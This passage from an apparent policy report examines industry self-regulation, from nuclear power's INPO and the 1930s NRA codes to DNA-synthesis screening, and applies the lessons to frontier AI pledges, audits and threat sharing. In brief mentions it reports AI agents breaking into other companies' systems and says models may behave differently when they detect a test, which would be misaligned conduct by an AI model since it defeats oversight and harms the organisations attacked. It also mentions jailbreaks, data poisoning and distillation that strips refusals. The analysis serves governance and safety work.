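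The most detailed account of how INPO works comes from another disaster inquiry. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy it. At the time INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. An inspection went roughly like this:

1. Every two years INPO sent about 20 people to each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.
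2. The team spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies as well as checking equipment.
3. INPO gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

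At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants that had received a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared the grade to an Academy Award. Because INPO kept the grades from the public, chief executives had to worry mainly about the opinion of their peers, who could judge an excuse better than most journalists.

Sites with high INPO grades also paid less for insurance. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to plants and could see the grades. The utilities jointly own it, so each has a financial stake in the others' accidents. The insurer also required plant owners to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, which none had ever tried to do. A utility could legally leave INPO but would have risked losing its insurance.

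INPO had about 400 employees, paid them salaries comparable to the industry's, and had a budget of $99 million for 2010. It could therefore hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

INPO's expertise, and the embarrassment it could cause, put pressure on a member that ignored it at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but closing the plant took an order from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including operators asleep on the job. INPO followed up with repeated letters and visits, but the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

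Joseph Rees, a political scientist cited by King and Lenox, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO met with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. This arrangement closely fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

Safety at US nuclear plants has improved since INPO was founded, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. By about 2010, according to the oil spill commission, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year and had cut what it calls collective radiation accident rates by a factor of six compared with the 1980s. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason why economists can study Responsible Care more easily than programmes in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened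 its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and plants had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a result like that depends on an assumption about what the plants would have done without INPO.

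The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether a body the industry pays can be impartial.

The conditions that helped INPO are changing. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for very small reactors. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If fear of the NRC helped create that culture, fewer inspections could weaken it. Insurers may replace some of the lost pressure, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether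 to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

### The industrial codes of 1933 to 1935

The National Recovery Administration (NRA) was a far bigger experiment, with much worse results. Prices and wages had collapsed in the Depression, and the Roosevelt administration thought competition was ruining companies. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry propose a "code of fair competition", which became binding once the president approved it. Companies that followed a code were exempt from antitrust law. In return, they had to accept minimum wages, shorter hours and the right of workers to bargain collectively.

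The NRA approved more than 500 codes in under two years. Trade associations drafted most of them and usually dominated the "code authorities" that ran them. The cotton industry's association wrote the first code, which limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week. Many codes banned sales below cost, and many made companies file their prices with the code authority, where competitors could see them. NRA officials mostly lacked the associations' knowledge of the industries, so they couldn't negotiate hundreds of codes with care.

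Prices rose, as the codes' drafters had intended. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian calculated that, over the three years after the policy began, prices in 19 industries averaged 23% above what they would otherwise have been. They blame the codes, and the tolerance of cartels that followed, for much of the slow recovery. Mark Chicu, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth (2013) found a more direct sign of collusion in the records of cement plants. Before the codes, a plant's price depended partly on its nearest rival's costs, as it should when two plants compete for the same customers, but this relationship disappeared under the codes.

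Gauti Eggertsson, another economist, defends the policy by arguing that ending deflation was worth some loss of competition. His argument is about the wider economy and is not evidence that the associations looked after consumers.

Compliance with the codes was good at first. Companies that signed up could display a blue eagle, and the government urged shoppers to buy only where they saw one. But the temptation to cheat grew as the codes succeeded, because a company gains most from cutting its price when its rivals are holding theirs. The temptation was strongest for companies with low costs. The economist Barbara Alexander (1997) argued that codes failed in industries where costs varied widely between companies.

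By the spring of 1934 violations were widespread, and the NRA was reluctant to test its powers in court. Prosecutions could make the system look absurd. In April 1934 a New Jersey judge jailed a tailor, Jacob Maged, for charging 35 cents to press a suit when the state's version of the codes set a minimum of 40. Many codes were already failing when the Supreme Court struck the system down in May 1935.

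The NRA had legal force and government backing, which Responsible Care lacked. These didn't help, partly because the government couldn't independently check what the associations asked for. An official who gives an association binding powers should therefore expect it to use them first to get what its members most want, which in 1933 was higher prices.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order genes from companies that make DNA to a requested sequence. Somebody could use the same service to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare every order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. They refuse suspicious orders and may report them to the authorities.

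The consortium has long claimed, based on its own estimate, that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Outsiders can't check this because there is no public sales register. Even if the figure is right, the scheme would stop less than 80% of dangerous orders, because a malicious customer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen and needs only one.

Screening also costs money, because harmless sequences often resemble dangerous ones and a biologist has to review each flagged order. A supplier outside the consortium saves that expense and can deliver sooner. The consortium can expel a member but has no power over a company that never joined.

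The US health department helped by publishing voluntary screening standards in 2010, when the consortium already had its own protocol. In 2023 it extended the standards to shorter strands and to makers of machines that customers use to make DNA in their own laboratories. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. That would have given suppliers outside the consortium a commercial reason to start screening without a law requiring it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

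Membership doesn't guarantee that a supplier's screening works. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 of them, including consortium members, had shipped the fragments. Assembling the fragments into a virus takes real skill, but screening is meant to catch such orders. The consortium's members were probably sincere about screening, but they had no regular adversarial test of whether it worked.

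Nobody knows whether the consortium has ever prevented an attack. An attacker who gives up after a refused order leaves little trace, and attacks of this kind are so rare that their absence proves little.

### What the better cases had in common

INPO has the best claim to success of the four, although its exact effect is unproven. It had few members, and all of them stood to lose if one had an accident. Inspectors could observe members' conduct, the penalties were real, and a public regulator could step in if self-regulation failed. The other three bodies each lacked at least two of these five conditions. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and some may have been unnecessary, since INPO had all five. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

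**Few members.** The 26 chief executives in INPO could meet in one room, whereas King and Lenox's sample of the chemical industry contained about 1,500 companies. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) looks easier still to coordinate, with six members, but it lacks INPO's full coverage of American plant operators. Some frontier developers, including Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese companies, are not members. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the files needed to run and modify a model, so anyone with suitable computers can use them. For risks such as help with making weapons, one careless source may therefore be enough to cause harm, as with the DNA suppliers.

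US utilities also competed with each other less than AI developers do. They had regulated markets and seldom lost customers to each other, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without much commercial risk. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

**A shared loss.** After Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility knew that one more accident could close them all. AI developers may come to believe the same if a model causes a disaster, because the public and legislators might not distinguish between AI companies, just as they didn't distinguish between chemical companies. After a smaller failure, one developer's customers could instead move to another. The utilities also insure one another, so they pay for each other's accidents however the public reacts. Frontier developers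 have no mutual insurer. A government could require one, although insurers would struggle to set premiums with so little history of claims.

**Observable conduct.** An inspector at a nuclear plant can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. Even the chemical industry had a federal emissions database, and without it nobody would have discovered that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other companies. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme needs "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but they see little of how a developer trains it or uses it internally. Experts also don't agree on how to measure a model's safety, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

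The oil spill commission thought a body like INPO would be harder to establish in offshore drilling than in nuclear power, because drilling technology was more varied, changed faster and contained more trade secrets. Frontier AI resembles drilling in all these respects. A rating system for developers would need new tests every few months, and the grades might not be comparable from one year to the next.

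**Real penalties.** INPO's penalties were mostly informal, but a low grade could raise a utility's insurance premiums and end an executive's career. FINRA can fine companies, as can NERC, which polices the reliability of the electricity grid. The FMF publishes no grades or penalties. Its 2025 revenue was $3 million, about 3% of INPO's 2010 budget. That would not pay for serious inspections even if its members agreed to them. Funding is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, since the members could multiply the budget at negligible cost to themselves.

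**A public regulator in reserve.** The NRC can refuse a licence or close a plant. As of October 2026, frontier models don't need approval from any US federal agency before release. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It can fine those that don't, but that is a much weaker power than closing a plant.

The oil spill commission describes two cases in which a voluntary scheme filled a gap in the law. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more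 than a billion gallons of ash. Each scheme gave the government a reason not to act, so an official should check that a new AI scheme won't be used to delay a law that is still needed.

The commission also thought a safety body should be separate from the industry's lobby. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards, many of which the government adopted as regulations, while campaigning against stricter rules. Industry officials told the commission that the standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could already meet. The FMF says it doesn't lobby, which gives it an advantage, but its board members come largely from their companies' policy teams. INPO's board, by contrast, consisted mainly of chief executives, who could order a plant manager to fix a problem.

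For now, an official can reasonably ask an association of AI developers to spread advice that its members would profit from following, such as how to prevent model theft. Responsible Care's accident record suggests that this can work without penalties. Making members delay a profitable model requires an outsider who can inspect the developer and a public body that can punish it, because the harm from an early release may fall mostly on other people, as pollution does. A government without such a regulator could try the method of the 2024 DNA framework and buy only from developers that accept inspection. This would put pressure on companies that want federal contracts, but hardly any on a developer abroad that gives its model away.

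## Turning a government request into joint safety commitments

A government with no regulator for frontier AI can still ask developers to make promises in public. The White House did so in July 2023 and again in September 2026. In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) collected similar promises from Chinese companies. The procedure, when complete, goes like this:

1. The government, or an association close to it, decides which companies to invite.
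2. The government and the companies agree on a text. The companies know the technology better, so they can steer the text towards things they already do.
3. The companies sign, preferably with their chief executives in front of cameras, which makes it embarrassing to back out.
4. A body stays in touch with the signatories, sets dates and settles what vague phrases mean.
5. Somebody checks whether the companies have kept their promises.

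Officials are often more eager to have companies sign safety commitments than to check whether the companies keep them. A signing ceremony makes the news, while checking takes years of staff time and money and may embarrass the officials who praised the companies.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, among them Nvidia and IBM, and Apple signed in July 2024. In a three-page document, the companies promised to:

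- test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming, with outsiders as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people identify AI-generated sound and pictures
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
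- research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers and students to benefit from it.

The commitments applied only to future models and were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could have signed without promising anything about its own next model. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

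Four of the seven original signatories announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) five days after the White House event. The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, so founding the FMF let the four show quick progress on at least one commitment. The FMF later published technical reports meant partly to help companies carry out their voluntary commitments, but it had no mandate to check whether they did. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration.

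### How well the companies complied

There was no official check on whether companies kept the commitments, so four university researchers did their own. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

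One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

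The averages for single commitments varied even more. Companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated content, but many got the points automatically because they had no audio or image models. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero (one passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores average 17%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

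A company could score low and still have kept its commitments, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well also has some reason not to explain how. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

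The six members of the FMF took the top six places, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned some points, since most of the companies credited with using a forum for sharing information on risks got that credit for belonging to the FMF. But this can explain only part of the gap, because the four indicators for the information-sharing commitment were worth 13 percentage points in total. More likely, companies already doing more safety work chose to join, the reverse of what happened with Responsible Care.

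The researchers also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behaviour. A company that had always paid outsiders to find bugs got the same credit as one that started because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show what they changed. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company, because the 2023 commitment to protect model weights covered some companies that mostly don't develop models.

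### China's commitments of December 2024

AIIA's text resembles the American one in content, but an association collected the signatures. The 17 companies named in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include most of the big Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the cloud arm of ByteDance. China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, signed too. The text has six commitments:

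- appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks throughout a model's life
- red-team models before releasing or updating them
- protect training data from tampering, and encrypt users' data
- monitor the hardware and software that models run on, and regularly test them for weaknesses
- tell the public about safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks
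- research the risks of new uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

AIIA's secretary-general, Yu Xiaohui, is also president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the institute of the industry ministry (MIIT) that houses AIIA's secretariat. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight. He cites the AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, that made recommendations and drafted a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes built on their work. A Chinese company might therefore read an AIIA pledge as an early version of future law.

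Singer also compares the text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments collected at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two share many promises and some identical phrases. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to define risks they would not tolerate and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model, while AIIA's text never requires a company to stop. The Seoul text also required companies to publish a safety framework, which governments expected before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Just before that summit, MLex (2025) reported that the number of Chinese companies on the Seoul list had grown considerably.

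CAICT launched an expanded version of AIIA's text at a state-backed conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carries CAICT's account and the full text. The new version added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against misuse of AI in high-risk settings. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the text into practice.

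It is unclear whether companies have agreed to the new version. It is written on behalf of members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a research network, and lists no companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a second round of commitments in which DeepSeek and some other companies did not take part. A reader commented there that this account is misleading because the July text was a work plan that nobody had yet been asked to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original promises. If so, the Chinese signatories did roughly what Wang and colleagues recommend, about seven months after signing. But a reader's comment is weak evidence, and the companies' descriptions of their own practices would still need checking.

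### The White House Accord of September 2026

The second American attempt came after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

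The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short accord. The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

The innermost layer is controls on the models themselves. During training and deployment, a company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely matches the summer's incidents. The outer layers oversee these controls. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and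 makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

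Unlike its predecessor, the Accord has an official body to follow it up, the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates. The dates in the table come from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which carried a Reuters report of the White House statement.

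| Layer of the Accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

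### Dealing with companies directly

No association took part in the Accord. The White House chose the guests, the executives signed for their own companies, and the task force deals directly with each company. This makes it clear who promised what. An executive who signed in person can't later blame a weak result on an association's committee, and officials with a question about one company's controls can ask that company.

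However, coverage depends on who is willing to sign. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A pledge by the whole FMF would have included both companies but left out xAI and Nvidia. Neither route would reach small developers. They have already complained about being left out after the White House met with the leading companies about frontier AI rules in August 2026 and kept the resulting rulebook private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. An open association could at least have shown the rules to every member.

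An association would mainly help after the signing. The Accord leaves the companies to write standards at regular meetings, and someone has to prepare drafts, compare test methods and keep a record of what was agreed. The FMF has staff to do this. It could also make a pledge a condition of membership, so that new members would take it on without another signing at the White House.

The disadvantage is that an association would put its own staff and committees between the government and the companies. Members might agree only to what the least willing member would accept, as happened with the oil industry's drilling standards. The association might also change the text later without making clear who still stands behind it, as AIIA's July 2025 update illustrates. It would be sensible for companies to sign individually, an association to draft the technical standards, and somebody outside both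 to check compliance.

### Five requirements for a pledge that can be checked

Whoever collects the signatures, a pledge needs five things before an outsider can tell whether a company has kept it:

1. **A named duty.** The text says which company must do what, in words that two readers would apply in the same way.
2. **A deadline.** Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say it is still working on it.
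3. **Published evidence.** The company, or someone else, releases enough for outsiders to judge.
4. **An independent checker.** Somebody the company can't overrule or dismiss examines the evidence, including the parts that must stay secret.
5. **A consequence.** Something unwelcome happens to a company that fails, even if it is only an official announcement that it failed.

Under the Accord's clause on controls, a developer has clearly failed to keep its promise if its model breaks into another company's system without the developer intending it, however good its procedures were. The rest of the clause is harder to apply because it asks for "robust" controls without defining them. The December dates are of limited help, since a company need only announce a process by 31 December. The minimum standards due a month later are described as "internal", so each company may be able to write its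 own. Six companies could then all meet the deadline with controls of very different strength.

Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has formed an internal team by 31 December if the company discloses it. Whether the team can delay a release matters more, but under the Accord companies agree only to "empower" it. The 2023 commitments used the same verb for trust and safety teams, and 14 of 16 companies published too little to earn the point for that commitment. A better clause would state who the team's leader reports to and whether the leader can halt a training run.

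The clause on outside auditors comes closest to independent checking, but the company picks the auditor and presumably pays the bill. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what was intended. An auditor could therefore approve a weak control because it works as designed, a problem that Responsible Care's certification shared. The deadline applies to hiring the auditor, so a contract signed on 30 December would meet it before the auditor had examined any model.

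The board committee has the loosest deadline, since companies will only "aim to" meet it. The committee is useful because its independent directors can question a chief executive and see secrets that no outsider would. But it is part of the company it reviews, and its duty is to receive reports rather than release them.

The remaining clauses can't be tested. The promise to meet regularly has no schedule and doesn't require the companies to publish the standards they agree on. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), if the companies create it, could take over that work. The sentence about codifying the steps into law commits nobody to support a bill, and it is a weak threat because, according to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

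None of the clauses requires a company to publish anything or sets a consequence for failure. Some pressure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can punish. But a company that says nothing about its audit avoids that risk, so unless the pledge requires publication, this enforcement gives companies a reason to publish less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the law behind it allows fines.

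The task force could fix much of this when it next meets the companies, by adding a clause along these lines:

> By 30 April 2027 each company will publish a report by its outside auditor listing the controls and models tested and the failures found. The auditor may leave out details that would help an attacker, but must say so. On 1 May the task force will publish the names of the companies that have not complied.

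The companies might well accept being named, since each could avoid it by meeting the deadline. They would probably resist a stronger consequence, such as a ban on releasing new models until the report appears. The task force would have trouble imposing such a consequence without a statute.

AIIA's text is stronger than the Accord on published evidence because its signatories promise to tell the public about their safety measures and the limits of their models. Several of its duties are also specific enough for an outsider with access to check, such as having a designated safety leader, encrypting users' data and red-teaming a model before each update. Others are too vague to check, such as the promise to set "realistic" baselines for risk, which each company defines for itself.

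The original AIIA text sets no deadlines and provides for no checking beyond the "oversight of all stakeholders", which in practice could mean nobody checks. CAICT's plan to test and verify would fill that gap if it is carried out. A company would find CAICT harder to dismiss than an auditor it had hired itself. But CAICT is not independent of the ministry, and it might hesitate to publish a failure that embarrassed a company the government was promoting. The AIIA text also names no penalty, but its signatories have more reason than the American ones to expect binding rules later, and they depend on the goodwill of the ministry behind the alliance. Foreign observers will seldom be able to tell whether these pressures made a company delay a model.

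## Sharing threat information through an association

In July 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to share information about risks with each other, but each has good reasons not to. A developer that describes a successful attack on its model admits a weakness to its closest competitors, who may be bidding for the same customers. If the report includes details of the accounts involved, the developer may also break privacy law or face a lawsuit. Most of the benefit goes to its rivals, since the developer already knows about the attack.

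AI providers are all worse off if none of them shares threat information. Someone who gets around one model's safeguards can try the same method on the others. An attacker who spreads requests evenly across five providers shows each one only a fifth of the activity, which may be too little to notice.

Through an association, six companies can share threat information under one contract, whereas sharing in pairs would require 15. The association's staff can remove the reporting company's name before passing a report on, and can notice when two reports describe the same attacker. Removing names gives limited protection in a body as small as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), though, because the details of an attack often show whose model it hit.

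A government agency could play the same role, but companies may fear what it would do with the information. By July 2026 the White House had imposed and then lifted an export control ban on Anthropic, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). A developer that has just found a dangerous ability in its model might prefer to discuss it with other developers first.

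### The FMF's agreement of March 2025

All the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. Before that, the FMF had mostly helped to alert researchers at other companies when a member published something relevant, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the new agreement covers:

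- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including information on who may be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

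Capabilities are probably the hardest of these to discuss, because a developer that warns its rivals about a new ability also reveals how far its research has got.

Only the six member companies receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A member may use a report to detect attacks, test its models, repair its own systems or train a model to close a known safety gap. It may not use the report simply to build a better product. That limit could be hard to enforce, because a set of difficult biology questions that a model should refuse might also help a developer make the model better at biology. The Forum's public descriptions mention no penalty for a member that misuses a report.

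A member can also sign the agreement and contribute nothing. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum's May brief said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no figures or examples, so an outsider can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the information.

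The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate called for secure channels with governments as well as companies, but its link to government is weaker than that. In May 2026, more than a year after the signing, the Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, carries a version of the Forum's brief on its website. That suggests the Forum has explained its system to officials, but not that it sends them reports.

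The brief also argues that voluntary sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. This argument is reasonable when applied to early warnings and near misses. It also suits the members, who could discuss their problems without a regulator listening. An official could accept it on condition that telling the association never replaces a legally required incident report.

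### Distillation by Chinese developers

In distillation, a developer sends another model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers object when a competitor does this to their models, which usually violates their terms of service. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it on a large scale.

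The main evidence that developers use the FMF against distillation is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts. The FMF's own accounts of its 2025 agreement, from before and after the report, don't mention distillation. The story is credible, but nobody outside knows what evidence the companies exchange, whether the other three members take part, or whether the exchange falls under the agreement.

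US officials soon made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo on 23 April that foreign actors were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to evade detection, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

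The advisory asked American companies to look for suspicious accounts, to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with cloud companies and API aggregators, which resell access to many developers' models through one interface. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that the Chinese companies used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions.

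The FMF can see only part of this. Three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run large cloud businesses, but none of its members is an aggregator. The advisory also lists xAI's Grok among the targets, and xAI isn't a member. It isn't publicly known whether evidence that members shared through the FMF reached the agencies.

Distillation matters to export policy because chip controls work by making computing power scarce. The advisory says that distillation reduces the need for computing power, electricity and basic research, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. A developer that copies good answers can skip some of the expensive trial and error that produced them. It still needs chips to train its model and serve customers, so distillation weakens the controls without making them useless. The size of the effect is uncertain because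 outsiders can't easily separate what a Chinese developer copied from what it worked out itself.

Distillation is a safety problem too. The copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals, so the copy may gain an ability without the original model's safeguards. If the copier then publishes the copy's weights, the original developer can't do anything about it.

Evidence of distillation is also useful in the argument over chip export controls. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that an American company also argued for controls on AI chips in its announcement about distillation. An opponent of the controls could use the same evidence to argue that they are easy to get round. American developers would gain commercially from action against cheaper Chinese competitors, so an official who hears a claim of distillation through an association should ask to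 see the data behind it.

### Cybersecurity's sharing centres and the missing AI centre

Other industries have shared warnings about hackers for decades through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A typical ISAC collects reports from members in one sector, removes identifying details and sends out warnings, including those it receives from the government. For example, WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gave water utilities a summary of the distillation advisory two days after the agencies published it. WaterISAC marked the summary "TLP:CLEAR", a standard label that lets anyone pass a message on. Stricter labels limit a message to the recipient's organisation or to named people.

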